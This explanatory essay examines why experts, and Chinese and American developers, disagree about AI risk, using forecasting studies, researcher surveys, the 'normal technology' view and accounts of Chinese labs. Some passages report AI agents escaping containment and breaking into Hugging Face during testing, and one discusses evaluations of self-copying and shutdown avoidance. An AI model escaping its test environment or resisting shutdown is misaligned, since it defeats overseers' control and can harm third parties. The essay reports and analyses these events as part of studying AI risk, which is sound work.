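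In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Cotra and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan discuss one such constraint, which Narayanan sees as a limit on AI development itself. Developers of a self-driving car or a travel-booking agent have to test it in real conditions and wait for it to fail, and the public may not want to be the test subjects. If that slows the development of more capable systems, capability forecasts should account for it. But people can also be slow to use a system that already exists, and someone who is calm because they expect slow adoption does not disagree with Cotra about capability. Her claim that the whole dispute is about timelines holds only if "timelines" covers both development and adoption.

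### Forecasters who agreed that powerful AI was coming

The most direct test of the thesis comes from the Forecasting Research Institute, an American organisation that studies how well people predict events. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 22 people, who spent eight weeks in April and May 2023 reading, arguing and making forecasts. Eleven were sceptics, of whom nine were "superforecasters" (people with a strong record of predicting many kinds of events) and two were specialists. The other eleven were specialists worried about AI. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant 31.

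Neither group changed its estimates much. The sceptics' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Some members of the worried group said they had lowered their estimates because governments and the public were paying more attention to AI after GPT-4 came out. Only extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years counted as an existential catastrophe.

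Yet both groups expected powerful AI, which the researchers defined as AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. The median chance of it by 2100 was 90% among the sceptics and 88% among the worried. If a catastrophe requires powerful AI, dividing each group's median for catastrophe by its median for powerful AI gives a rough chance of catastrophe, given powerful AI, of 0.13% for the sceptics and 23% for the worried. The capability forecasts do not explain this difference, which is a factor of about 170. On these figures the sceptics are an extreme version of C.

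Defenders of the thesis can point to another question in the same study, in which the researchers asked when AI would displace humans as the primary force that determines what happens in the future. The worried group's median answer was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450, even though both groups expected AI to outdo people at most mental work within the century. Some sceptics argued that AI would also need strong physical abilities to do severe harm, and that a long tail of tasks would still require people. These arguments are close to Cotra's diagnosis.

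The gap also narrowed when the researchers asked about the next thousand years and counted more kinds of harm, such as the loss of half the world's population or very low well-being. The median estimates were then 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the worried group. This fits the idea that they disagree mostly about timing. But the researchers changed the deadline and the list of harms at once, so it is unclear how much each change narrowed the gap.

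Rosenberg and colleagues list four main causes of the disagreement. The groups differed on how long AI would take to far surpass humans in every relevant domain, how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, whether killing everyone would remain difficult even for an advanced AI, and how well society would respond. The first is about capability. The difficulty of killing everyone is partly about capability and partly about how robust humanity is. The other two are separate questions, since two people could agree about every task an AI can perform and still disagree about its goals and society's response.

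The researchers also looked for questions whose answers would bring the groups closer together by 2030. They scored each question by how much a typical pair from opposite sides could expect to converge after learning the answer. One of the best was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The pair could expect that answer to narrow a gap of 22.7 percentage points by only about 1.2. Many questions about ordinary AI progress and its near-term economic effects would narrow the gap even less. Agreeing on what AI could do by 2030 would therefore have left most of the disagreement in place.

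The sceptics generally distrusted theoretical arguments but said that real demonstrations of dangerous capabilities would change their minds, and the worried group would have relaxed somewhat if years passed without one. The July 2026 attack is roughly such a demonstration, although breaking into a company is different from surviving attempts at shutdown. Another informative question for each group was whether its own peers would change their minds. If engineers in Shenzhen and San Francisco look to their colleagues in the same way, the two communities could read the same evidence and keep disagreeing for some time.

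The study is small, and the researchers chose the participants because they disagreed, so it cannot show how common either view is. People connected with the project's funder or with effective altruism, a movement that pays close attention to such risks, suggested the worried participants. The team published a journal version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, in 2025, but the forecasts in the 2024 report date from the spring of 2023. Their age matters less for testing the thesis than it would for making predictions, because the thesis is about how people's beliefs fit together.

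Differences in capability forecasts may also result from an earlier disagreement about evidence. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a working paper listed by the business school INSEAD, sorts disagreements among guests on Lex Fridman's podcast by the type of premise in dispute. It says that Marc Andreessen, an investor who dismisses existential risk, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects misaligned AI to kill everyone, differ over whether arguments for existential risk have any testable content and whether the story of an AI escaping is coherent. Their different forecasts of what an escaped system would do follow from those disagreements. If that is right, showing Andreessen a better capability forecast would not help much, because he rejects the kind of argument that produced it. Rosenberg and colleagues found that the sceptics they studied similarly doubted that arguments with many theoretical steps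 were any use for forecasting.

### Researchers who imagined the same AI

A much larger survey included the question that would separate B from C. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports answers from 2,778 people who had published at six leading AI venues. The research group AI Impacts ran the survey in October 2023, 15 months before DeepSeek released R1, so its forecast dates are also out of date. The researchers defined high-level machine intelligence as machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They told respondents to assume that such machines would exist at some point and asked how good or bad the long-run effect on humanity would be.

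Agreeing on capability did not lead respondents to agree on danger. They were all imagining machines that met the same definition, but their estimates of the danger differed at least fivefold. About 42% gave less than a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction, 38% gave at least 10%, and one in ten gave at least 25%.

Cotra could reply that the respondents imagined the same starting point but disagreed about what would happen next. The survey does show uncertainty about this. The median respondent thought it about as likely as not that, if AI did nearly all research, technological progress would become more than ten times faster within five years. The median estimate of the chance that AI would be vastly better than humans at everything was 10% two years after high-level machine intelligence and 60% after thirty years. That uncertainty may explain some of the spread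 in danger estimates, but medians cannot show whether the people who expected explosive progress also feared extinction.

Changes over time look like a poor test of whether concern follows capability forecasts. The forecast date for an even chance of high-level machine intelligence moved from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 a year later, but concern did not rise. The median estimates of the chance of human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment stayed at 5% or 10%, depending on the wording, and the average chance of an extremely bad outcome fell from 14% to 9%. The question about outcomes told people to assume that the machines existed, and the extinction questions in both surveys had no deadline, so someone who was sure that such machines would come eventually had no reason to change either answer when the date moved.

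The forecasts also depend heavily on wording. Grace and colleagues got an even-odds date of 2047 when they asked about machines doing every task, and 2116 when they asked about every occupation. Respondents who were asked how likely high-level machine intelligence was by certain years put it 34 years away, while those who were asked in which year it would reach a certain likelihood put it 17 years away. It is therefore hard to say that two researchers agree about future capability unless we know they answered the same question in the same form.

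### Asian and Western researchers

In AI Impacts' 2016 survey of researchers, respondents with first degrees from Asia gave even odds of high-level machine intelligence within about 30 years, compared with 74 years for those with first degrees from North America. In 2023, respondents with first degrees from Asia still expected it earlier, by 11 years, than everyone else combined. The two gaps use different comparison groups, so the fall from 44 years to 11 is only a rough guide to how far opinions converged.

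In 2023 the Asian-educated researchers also gave higher odds of extinction, with a median of 10% compared with 5% for both North America and Europe. On the question that assumed the machines existed, however, Asian and North American respondents gave the same median of 5% to an extremely bad outcome. These results are only weak evidence for the thesis, which predicts that a group with earlier forecasts will be more concerned overall even if it sees the same danger once the machines exist. The questions were worded differently and set no deadline, and because people tend to answer in round numbers, a small shift in opinion can move a median from 5% to 10%.

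The regional results are harder to reconcile with Chan's account. In 2023, at least, the researchers educated in Asia did not expect less of AI or see less danger in it. If Chinese developers say less about catastrophic risk than American ones, nothing in the survey suggests that low capability forecasts are the reason. But this evidence is indirect. "Asia" covers many countries besides China, and the figures for Asia include graduates of Tsinghua University who work in California. Most of the respondents were probably not developers of leading models, and none of the dates refer to takeoff, which Chan says Chinese companies consider remote.

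### Tools and agents

A more recent survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025), asked researchers directly about the beliefs behind their views. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of them authors at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and received 111 responses. He defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. Respondents rated nine statements, five of which bear on the thesis, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

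| Statement | Agree | Safety researchers (average) | Academics (average) | Industry (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
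| Catastrophic risks are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |

The first two rows support the thesis. The safety researchers, who were the most worried, also thought AGI was closer and that existing methods could reach it. But they differed from the other groups even more about whether people could switch off a badly behaved AI. That belief is about how dangerous AI would be at a given level of capability, unless resisting shutdown counts as a capability, which brings back the problem of definition. The safety researchers' averages are all consistent with only seven respondents, so a larger sample could easily change the order of these gaps. Most of the safety researchers also came from the fellowship programme that funded the survey.

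Field finds that the answers form two clusters. People who see AI as a controllable tool tend to think that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can turn them off, and that the risks are overstated. People who see it as an uncontrollable agent expect drives for self-preservation and think researchers should worry about catastrophe. The first group wanted AGI sooner, but this preference does not show when they expected it.

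Although 42% of respondents agreed that AGI was too far away to worry about, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. If the same people answered both questions, at least 19% agreed with both statements. These respondents may have been thinking of dangers that do not require AGI, such as misuse of weaker systems.

Field suggests that much of the scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with safety research. About 63% of respondents had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same useful things, such as resources and their own survival. Those who knew the idea better were less likely to call the risks overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in that answer. Worry may also lead people to read more about safety. When Field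 gave each respondent a short passage to read, in some cases by an author who warns of the dangers, their opinions hardly changed.

Field gives no results by country, so his survey cannot show whether the regional pattern of 2023 has lasted. One respondent commented that "Intelligence and Autonomy are orthogonal", meaning that a system can gain a great deal of one without gaining the other. The respondent thought current language models had broad understanding but no motives of their own. Someone who expects that to remain true could accept Amodei's forecast of how intelligent AI will be, and when, and still think his fear of losing control of it is misplaced.

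## The view that capable AI need not transform or endanger society

Field's respondent separated intelligence from autonomy. People who hold the separability view go further and separate capability from its effects on society, because a great deal has to happen before a model's success in a test leads to any change in the outside world. They therefore see little reason to worry more when a better model comes out.

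The fullest statement of the view is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They consider AI "normal" in the way electricity is. They expect it to have profound effects, but think people and institutions will have time to shape those effects.

### From invention to adoption

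The essay divides the path from laboratory to society into stages. Invention is the development of new methods, such as large language models, and innovation turns those methods into products. Adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use a product. Diffusion is the wider spread of its use, which may require firms, laws and social norms to change. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides based on the essay, Narayanan gives an example in which language models were the invention and AI code editors the product. Individuals then began to make simple apps with these editors, and the last stage would be extreme personalisation.

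Each stage limits how quickly AI can affect society. A model that does well in tests may still make a poor product, users need time to learn it, and organisations change more slowly than users do. Air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the drawbacks of the delay are obvious. A better model does little to speed up these later stages. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore told readers who adopted their view after being disappointed by GPT-5 that they had misunderstood it. The view predicts slow effects even if capabilities advance rapidly, so neither a weak model nor a breakthrough is evidence about whether it is right.

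The evidence has to come from how people use AI. In September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out in their newsletter, named AI as Normal Technology after their essay, that fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users had used its "thinking" models on any given day, almost a year after the first one was released. A survey had found that most American doctors used AI, but much of that use was for chores such as transcribing notes. The share who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024.

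The same newsletter contains a counterexample. Use of thinking models rose dramatically when OpenAI made GPT-5 switch to them automatically, removing a barrier that had lasted nearly a year. Narayanan and Kapoor reasonably take this as evidence that products matter more than models. But it also suggests that some barriers to adoption come only from awkward design, which a company can fix quickly, while others, such as a doctor's liability for malpractice, may last for decades.

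### Capability and power

Slow adoption explains why powerful AI might change the economy gradually, but not why it would be safe. Narayanan and Kapoor make a separate case for safety, and they say a reader can consistently accept one argument and reject the other. They argue that the danger depends on a system's power, meaning its ability to change its environment, and that intelligence is only one source of power. A system also needs permissions, money and equipment, which people control. An AI that improved its own design would still face those limits, so they do not expect recursive self-improvement to lead to superintelligence. They also think people can control AI without first giving it the right goals, and that this "doesn't even seem particularly hard".

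Narayanan and Kapoor add that AI has less room to outperform people at most real tasks than it had at chess. They predict that it will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes much of their view, including the claims that advanced AI will spread slowly and that control without alignment is enough. Scott Alexander, who wrote the response, argues that evolution never selected humans for forecasting, so there is no reason to think they are near the limit of what is possible. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that human ability depends on tools, including AI, and will rise as the tools improve, though this reply is weaker if the tools end up doing nearly all the work.

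Kapoor and Narayanan concede in a footnote that their thesis may be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. The South China Morning Post's *China races against US for AI's holy grail* (2026) reported in June that Anthropic saw its Mythos model getting closer to recursive self-improvement and that Chinese developers were trying to catch up. A month earlier, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *AI as Normal Technology*, criticised Google's claim that its agents had built an operating system for about $900, but granted that agents can now work on certain kinds of tasks for very long periods with little or no human help. Both developments concern capability, so neither refutes the view that capable AI need not transform or endanger society. They do, however, bring AI closer to recursive self-improvement, the condition under which Kapoor and Narayanan would most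 doubt that view.

### AGI as a worker

The way Chinese developers talk about AGI partly reflects this outlook. At the laboratories that Graylin and colleagues describe, people define it as AI that is "smart enough to do human work", not as a conscious or godlike system, and they treat it as one long-term goal among several. Interconnected reports that researchers at several laboratories gave an even more modest definition, all in the same words: "AGI is when the AI can replace me!" They were cheerful about being replaced and expected to move on to something else.

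Afra Wang, who was on the same tour, suspects they were being careful. She writes in *Mandate of AI* that when foreigners may write down whatever you say, the safest future to predict is your own redundancy. She notes that the founders of DeepSeek, Moonshot and the startup MiniMax have publicly said they are building towards AGI.

Although the definition makes AGI sound like an ordinary employee, the employees in question do AI research, so a system that could replace them could do AI research too. Many American developers would call that the start of recursive self-improvement and expect a runaway process. The Chinese researchers describe the same capability but expect to change careers. The separability view could explain this difference, but it is also possible that the researchers never considered recursive self-improvement, or considered it and kept quiet.

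The Chinese government also treats AI mainly as a practical tool. Through its "AI+" plan of 2025 and its five-year plan of March 2026, it aims to spread AI through every industry. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, says that delivering AI to everyone matters more to China than the grand narrative of AGI. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes provinces investing in companies whose systems learn from workers on factory floors, partly in the hope of reviving a sluggish economy and coping with an ageing population.

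This resembles Narayanan and Kapoor's outlook, since they also think AI's benefits come from its use. But they think slow adoption makes AI safer because it gives people time to notice problems. The Chinese government is trying to speed up adoption, which would leave less time for that.

Some Chinese developers see adoption as a way to make AI more capable. According to *Wuhan's AI Development*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, developers in that city expect AGI to emerge from data on the whole of human activity, which they plan to collect by deploying AI widely. A policy of putting AI into factories is therefore poor evidence that the people carrying it out have no interest in AGI.

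### Self-improving software and intelligence in the physical world

Zilan Qian (2026) writes in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* that American frontier laboratories expect AI that is good at coding and research to build its own successor, in a loop that runs entirely in software. Many Chinese scientists, according to Qian, instead think human-level intelligence has to come from acting in the physical world.

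Zhang Peng, the chief executive of Z.ai, describes how that would work. Developers first build a "brain" that handles language and images and can judge what it perceives in the physical world. They then give it hands and feet, so that it can repeatedly predict what an action will do, carry it out, and learn from the result. Eddie Wu of Alibaba argues that this loop needs the physical world because existing data, however vast, contains only what people have already expressed.

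A coding agent can rerun a test in seconds, but a robot that stacks shelves learns only as fast as it can stack them, unless its developers use simulations or many robots at once. Qian therefore finds that the Chinese loop takes much longer to close than the one American executives expect to close within months.

The claim that intelligence needs a body is about how hard AGI is to build, so it lowers forecasts of AI capability without changing how dangerous AGI would be if it were built. Wu expects the process to end in intelligence that surpasses its own training, and by then the system would have a body. If power is the ability to change one's environment, a robot has more of it than a chatbot. The embodiment claim supports the separability view only with the further assumption that such a system would remain a tool. Wang makes this connection, writing that the embodied vision keeps AI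 an instrument, deployed in factories and hospitals, and that instruments fit more easily into a state plan.

Qian qualifies the contrast because she finds no consensus among Chinese companies. She notes that DeepSeek shows no clear interest in robots and that Z.ai treats coding agents as central. Chinese laboratories also work on self-improving software without calling it recursive self-improvement. MiniMax claimed in February 2026 that AI was generating 80% of its newly committed code. The state-backed Shanghai Innovation Institute said its system had discovered more than 100 new neural network designs in two days and that data from its agents' work went straight back into training.

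CSET's *China's Embodied AI* notes that Chinese authors use "embodiment" for virtual systems as well as physical ones, so some of what they call embodied AI may be close to what Americans call agents. The two sides therefore differ more clearly in how they describe AGI than in what their companies build.

### Services, models and the 45-degree line

China's AI rules put part of the separability view into practice. Nathan Labenz, host of The Cognitive Revolution, understands them to apply to the AI services that companies offer to the public, not to the underlying models. When he asked sensitive questions in several Chinese apps, answers began to appear and then vanished, apparently because a monitor separate from the model had rejected them.

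People he met in China also gave him a practical reason for regulating services. The newest models have trillions of parameters, so a disturbed person cannot download one to a laptop and do harm with it. Businesses will run these models, and governments can regulate businesses. In the South China Morning Post's *What a visit to China’s AI labs reveals* (2026), Dai Jiarun, who co-founded an AI safety laboratory at Fudan University in Shanghai, says that a model's abilities, its running costs and the access it is given matter more than its openness. He adds that attackers can exploit closed models too.

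The distinction affects safety comparisons. A test of a bare open-weight model leaves out the monitor, so it can make a Chinese product look less protected than it is for users in China. But people abroad can download the bare model, so a worst-case test should cover it.

Zhou Bowen, the director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, takes a different approach, though people sometimes group it with these ideas because it is also Chinese and pragmatic. At Shanghai's World AI Conference in 2024, he proposed a "45-degree line", on which capability and safety rise together. A developer should keep a model's safety score at least as high as its capability score, measured on the same scale. Under this rule, a more capable model needs more protection whatever people use it for. The rule would not allow a very capable model with modest safeguards, which might be acceptable on the separability view as long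 as nobody gave it important work or wide access.

By Zhou's standard, Chinese developers need to improve. Concordia AI's ratings put closed models, mostly American, at or slightly above the line and open-weight models, mostly Chinese, generally below it. The result depends on how evaluators set the two scales. A model that scores 60 on both would fall below the line if evaluators rescaled capability so that the same model scored 70.

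Labenz also sees an implication that there is little point in building safeguards for capabilities that do not exist yet. A developer that waited for those capabilities to appear would be below the line until its safeguards were ready.

### Harms that do not need adoption

The separability view is most convincing for harms that depend on wide use. Job loss is the clearest example, because AI can't replace many workers until many employers have reorganised their work around it. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, Derek Thompson (2026) asked whether AI is normal and accepted that its effects on work had been slow. American unemployment was below 5%, economic growth was average, and employment and wages were rising even in some jobs that had looked vulnerable. Averages like these can hide losses among smaller groups, such as young people looking for a first job, but they do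 not suggest a sudden transformation.

Thompson disagreed with Narayanan and Kapoor about the danger. In their reply, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), the two conceded that an attacker "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption".

Slow adoption can reduce job losses far more than it reduces the chance of a successful attack, as some invented figures show. Suppose a model would eliminate 10% of jobs if every employer adopted it. If only 5% of employers do, and they are typical, it eliminates 0.5% of jobs. Now suppose 2,000 people want to use the same model for an attack, each with a 1% chance of success. If all of them use it, at least one will almost certainly succeed. If only 5% do, the chance that at least one of those 100 attackers succeeds is still 63% (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰).

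The expected number of successful attacks does fall by 95%, from 20 to one. That would be a great improvement for ordinary fraud, but even one success could be catastrophic if the attack can kill a million people. Attackers may also adopt AI faster than employers, because they don't need a legal department's approval.

Accidents are an even harder case for this view. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2025 that AI's risks materialise "when AI is deployed, not when it is developed". The agents that broke into Hugging Face were being tested, which most people would call part of development. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that running an agent with a route to the internet is already a kind of deployment. Their claim would then fit the incident, but it would be less reassuring, because society would no longer have a period between development and deployment in which to prepare.

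The accident also bears on their claim that control is not especially hard. OpenAI failed to contain its agents, and AISI's test environment failed to contain Kimi K3. These may have been engineering mistakes that better-built environments would prevent. If so, control needs no scientific breakthrough, as Narayanan and Kapoor say. But the failures happened at two well-resourced organisations, one of them a government institute that specialises in such tests.

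### When open weights leave the country

Regulating services works only where the regulator can reach whoever runs them, as it often can inside China. Labenz thinks the Chinese authorities could press cloud providers to drop a dangerous model and might find an unregistered operator by its electricity use. Outside China, anyone with the hardware can run a published model without the protections that Chinese rules require.

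Dai's point about cost still holds to some extent. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte each, just loading it takes 2.8 terabytes of memory, roughly 90 times what a laptop with 32 gigabytes has. Most lone amateurs therefore can't run it, but a government could, as could a criminal group with enough money to rent the machines. Developers can also use a large published model to help train a smaller one, so its size protects people only for a while.

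Chinese developers disagree about whether to publish their largest models. Some told Interconnected that publishing a model of a trillion parameters or more was a waste because nobody could run it locally, and that selling access made more sense. Others thought they needed an open model of that size to be taken seriously. If the first group is right, publishing the largest models does little for ordinary users and mostly benefits the organisations with the most computing power, including hostile ones.

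The Chinese government may also be having doubts. Graylin and colleagues cite reports from July 2026 that it was considering tighter export controls on advanced models and had met companies about restricting foreign access to the strongest ones, including some not yet released. Laboratory leaders told Graylin and colleagues that they felt no pressure to stop publishing weights. Adopting export controls would depart from regulating only services, because the controls would apply to the model itself. But the government might want them to protect a commercial or military advantage, so they would not by themselves be evidence of concern about catastrophe.

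Labenz considers the effect on other countries a blind spot in Chinese thinking, especially for biological weapons. A pathogen made abroad with a Chinese model could spread to China, and removing the model from China's internet would no longer help.

### Resilience and defence

Narayanan and Kapoor's main answer to these dangers is resilience, meaning society's capacity to withstand and recover from harm. They regard restrictions on models as brittle. Open-weight models are so close to the frontier that a ban would work for only months, and a cheaper way of training models could defeat it. To make the ban last, governments would need to control what companies and researchers publish, and would probably want more control with each new generation of models.

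They cite programs that search software for flaws, which have outperformed unaided humans for years and which anyone can download. Attackers could use these tools, but defenders used them too, and had better access to the systems they were testing. The tools ended up strengthening security. They don't claim that such transitions are painless. In the early years of the internet, for example, 15-year-olds brought down major shopping sites.

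People who hold this view would try to stop biological attacks at the stages after an attacker has obtained instructions. Someone with instructions from an AI still needs materials, specialised equipment and practical skill. Governments can require companies that make synthetic DNA to screen orders, and can track dangerous materials. Unlike controls on any one country's models, these measures help whether the instructions came from a Chinese model, an American model or a textbook.

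But defences have to spread too. Narayanan and Kapoor worry about schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies, the kind of organisation that by their own account adopts technology slowly. An attacker can use a new model on the day it comes out, while a hospital may need a budget, a contractor and a committee's approval before it can use the same model to find its own weaknesses. If adoption is as slow as the essay claims, defenders will be exposed for longer. Central fixes help somewhat, since a browser maker can protect millions of people with one update, but many hospitals and power grids run old software that nobody updates that way.

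The authors admit that American governments have so far done little to build resilience. Their conclusion that very capable AI need not lead to catastrophe therefore depends on governments and institutions investing in defence in time. A person could agree with all of this and still be very worried, because the investment has hardly begun.

### Belief, value or convenience

Much of the view that capable AI need not transform or endanger society rests on factual claims that researchers can test. They can measure how quickly hospitals adopt AI, how often AI agents escape containment, and whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new model. So far, evidence on employment supports the view, while evidence on autonomous agents counts against it.

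The view also contains a value judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor call it "as much a prescription as a prediction", and they object to restrictions partly because these burden companies and users who have done nothing wrong. Someone who cared less about that burden, or more about a small chance of disaster, could accept all their factual claims and still want to restrict models.

The view would be convenient for a developer that is behind, because it implies that lagging in capability matters less than putting AI to good use, and that publishing a powerful model is acceptable if somebody regulates the services built on it. Qian suspects that the idea of embodied AGI is convenient in a similar way. Chinese companies are short of chips but have strong factories, so they have an incentive to believe in a route to AGI that depends less on chips and more on manufacturing. She applies the same reasoning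 to Americans, who have plenty of chips but less manufacturing, and who believe in a route based on software.

Convenience cannot be the whole explanation. Narayanan and Kapoor work at an American university and have no need to excuse a lag in AI development. Zhang Bo of Tsinghua University now argues that the last stage in reaching AGI is interaction with the physical world. He pioneered research on embodied AI in China in the 1980s, long before the United States restricted chip exports. The chip shortage may help to explain why so many others now agree with him, and Qian thinks that constraint, policy and sincere belief have probably developed together. If the shortage is the main reason for their interest in embodied AI, Chinese developers should lose that interest once they can buy all the chips they want.

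## The case that values and culture explain the difference

Two engineers can agree on the facts and still disagree about whether to release a model, because they value the outcomes differently. Suppose both believe that releasing it early would bring a large economic gain and a 1% chance of catastrophe. One thinks the catastrophe would be 50 times as bad as the gain is good, so her expected loss is half the gain and she would release the model. The other thinks it would be 200 times as bad, so his expected loss is twice the gain and he would wait.

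When people say that Chinese and American developers have different values, they sometimes mean that Chinese developers give more weight to growth and to the danger of falling behind. Others mean that upbringing and tradition shape which questions people ask at all. An engineer who has never wondered whether AI could escape human control has no estimate of the risk, so his lack of concern doesn't show that he finds it acceptable. These two claims lead to different predictions. A difference in weights should persist after a long discussion of the facts, while an engineer who had never considered the question might start to worry soon after somebody raised it.

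### Growth, safety and falling behind

An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, finds that Western and Chinese official documents have different priorities. The White House's 2022 AI Bill of Rights and the EU's AI Act present AI mainly as a threat to people's rights. In its founding AI strategy, China's government wrote about productive forces, national power and "the great rejuvenation of the Chinese nation". But the article compares documents about rights with an industrial strategy. The White House also published an AI plan in July 2025 called *Winning the Race*, and China also has detailed AI rules. The documents also record what governments want, and whether that affects what engineers say depends on institutions.

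Americans fear falling behind too. Labenz estimates in The Cognitive Revolution that about half of American arguments over AI policy end when someone says "but China", meaning that any restraint would hand the lead to Beijing. The fear also depends on a factual belief about what the leading country would do with its advantage. A Chinese engineer and an American engineer may value safety equally, yet both refuse to slow down because each expects the other's country to exploit a lead.

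Income is a better reason to expect people in different countries to weigh risks and benefits differently. An extra $1,000 a year matters more to a family living on $10,000 than to one living on $80,000, so people in a poorer country can reasonably accept more risk for the same gain. Engineers at China's leading labs are well paid, but they may be considering what their compatriots would gain.

### What Lambert found in Chinese labs

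The best-known evidence that Chinese engineers do not ask about long-term risk comes from Nathan Lambert, an American researcher who builds open models and joined the tour of Chinese labs in spring 2026. In Interconnects' *Notes from inside China's AI labs*, he writes that far fewer researchers there than in the United States had sophisticated opinions about the long-term social risks of their models. When he asked more philosophical questions, researchers reacted with "a simple confusion", as if he had made a category error. One cited in reply the writer Dan Wang's idea that engineers run China and lawyers run the United States.

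Lambert first attributed this to the scientists' "extreme humility" and wrote that they did not want to comment on issues they were not informed about. On 7 May he corrected the passage to say that humility could play a part, but so did their upbringing and a political system that does not encourage debate about how society should change.

Given the correction, engineers who seem confused may have learned that discussing the subject brings no reward, and perhaps trouble. Such engineers could have firm opinions and still look blank when a foreigner asks for them, whereas engineers who were merely humble might happily discuss the subject after reading about it.

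A commenter on the article, who claims to work at one of the labs Lambert named, was less impressed by the engineering culture he had praised. The commenter wrote that building superintelligence takes people "mature enough to take responsibility for intelligence" and thinking that spans science, politics and morality, but that in practice a pure engineering mindset and "power" often overwhelm those broader perspectives. We cannot verify where the commenter works. If the claim is true, at least one developer understands the question and blames colleagues and hierarchy for neglecting it, which fits Lambert's corrected explanation better than his original one.

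Another reader of Interconnects blamed education. The reader wrote that Chinese universities offer far less general education than American ones, so engineers leave social and ethical issues to experts in those fields. Many Chinese scholars debate AI's effects on society, but rarely with the people who build it.

The commenter from the lab also gave a reason to distrust what visitors see. Lambert found only respect between rival labs, but the commenter said that tribalism was real and that people probably did not want to show it to a guest. The visits were also brief, with Lambert's group going to five companies and Tsinghua University in 36 hours. Kevin Xu, another member of the group, writes in Interconnected's *ChinAI Mood* (2026) that some hosts received the group in conference rooms so large that the visitors looked like foreign dignitaries. The group did not ask about smuggled chips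 because, he writes, they "had no interest in being naughty guests".

Language may account for some of the confusion. Lambert says that 30% of the group spoke Mandarin and that he put his questions to researchers who spoke good English. Someone who can explain a training run in a second language may still struggle to discuss moral philosophy in it.

The visitors were also comparing different kinds of people. Many of the researchers they met were doctoral students in their mid-twenties on long internships. Lambert and Kevin Xu contrast them with Americans who discuss AI on podcasts or lobby politicians, but junior engineers at American companies would be a fairer comparison. According to Kevin Xu, when the visitors asked specifically about safety, the researchers all believed that AI should not do bad things, and that their government could and should make sure of it. Since they had an opinion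 about who should be responsible for safety, they had evidently understood the question.

### Students at Tsinghua and Peking University

A survey can reach similar people without a foreign visitor present. In *Survey*, Corvino and Li (2024) questioned 1,028 students in April 2024, about half at Tsinghua and half at Peking University, through online platforms open only to current students. They borrowed much of their wording from American polls, mainly by YouGov and Rethink Priorities in 2023, so they could compare the answers.

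| Question | Chinese students | US adults |
|---|---|---|
| Support a six-month pause on large AI systems | 35% | 51% to 61% |
| Worry little or not at all about AI's effects on their own lives | 49% | 72% |
| Want the government to regulate AI | 85% | 70% |
| Think AI will become more intelligent than people | 50% | 67% |
| Think AI could threaten the human race | 17% | 44% |

About 80% of the Chinese students agreed that AI would do more good than harm, and 7.5% disagreed. But they were less likely than the Americans to say they were largely unworried about AI's effects on their own lives, so general Chinese optimism about AI does not explain the results.

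The answers also suggest that the question of catastrophe makes sense to young Chinese engineers and scientists. Only 19% were neutral or unsure about whether AI could threaten humanity, while 64% rejected the idea. When Corvino and Li asked which of AI's risks concerned them most, existential risk was the second most common first choice, after surveillance and loss of privacy. Students ranked AI last as a cause of extinction, behind nuclear war, climate change, pandemics and natural disasters, but American adults had also ranked it last in a similar list.

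Fewer students than Americans expected AI to surpass human intelligence, but this seems to explain only part of the difference between the two groups. If everyone who saw a threat also expected AI to become more intelligent than people, about 35% of the students who expected such AI thought it could threaten humanity (17 out of 50), compared with 66% of the Americans (44 out of 67). The remaining difference could come from students thinking such AI is less likely to be dangerous, which would not be a difference in values. The question about a pause comes closest to measuring values, but a student might oppose a pause because they expect other countries to ignore it.

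None of these comparisons is exact. The American percentages come from several polls, and the 44% is the share who thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would cause human extinction, a more specific claim than a threat to the human race. Elite students also differ from the general public in more than nationality. Corvino and Li note that respondents gave their WeChat IDs to receive payment, which may have encouraged safe answers to political questions, such as the one on regulation. The students also answered more than two years before the attack on Hugging Face.

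### Whether optimism follows tradition or growth

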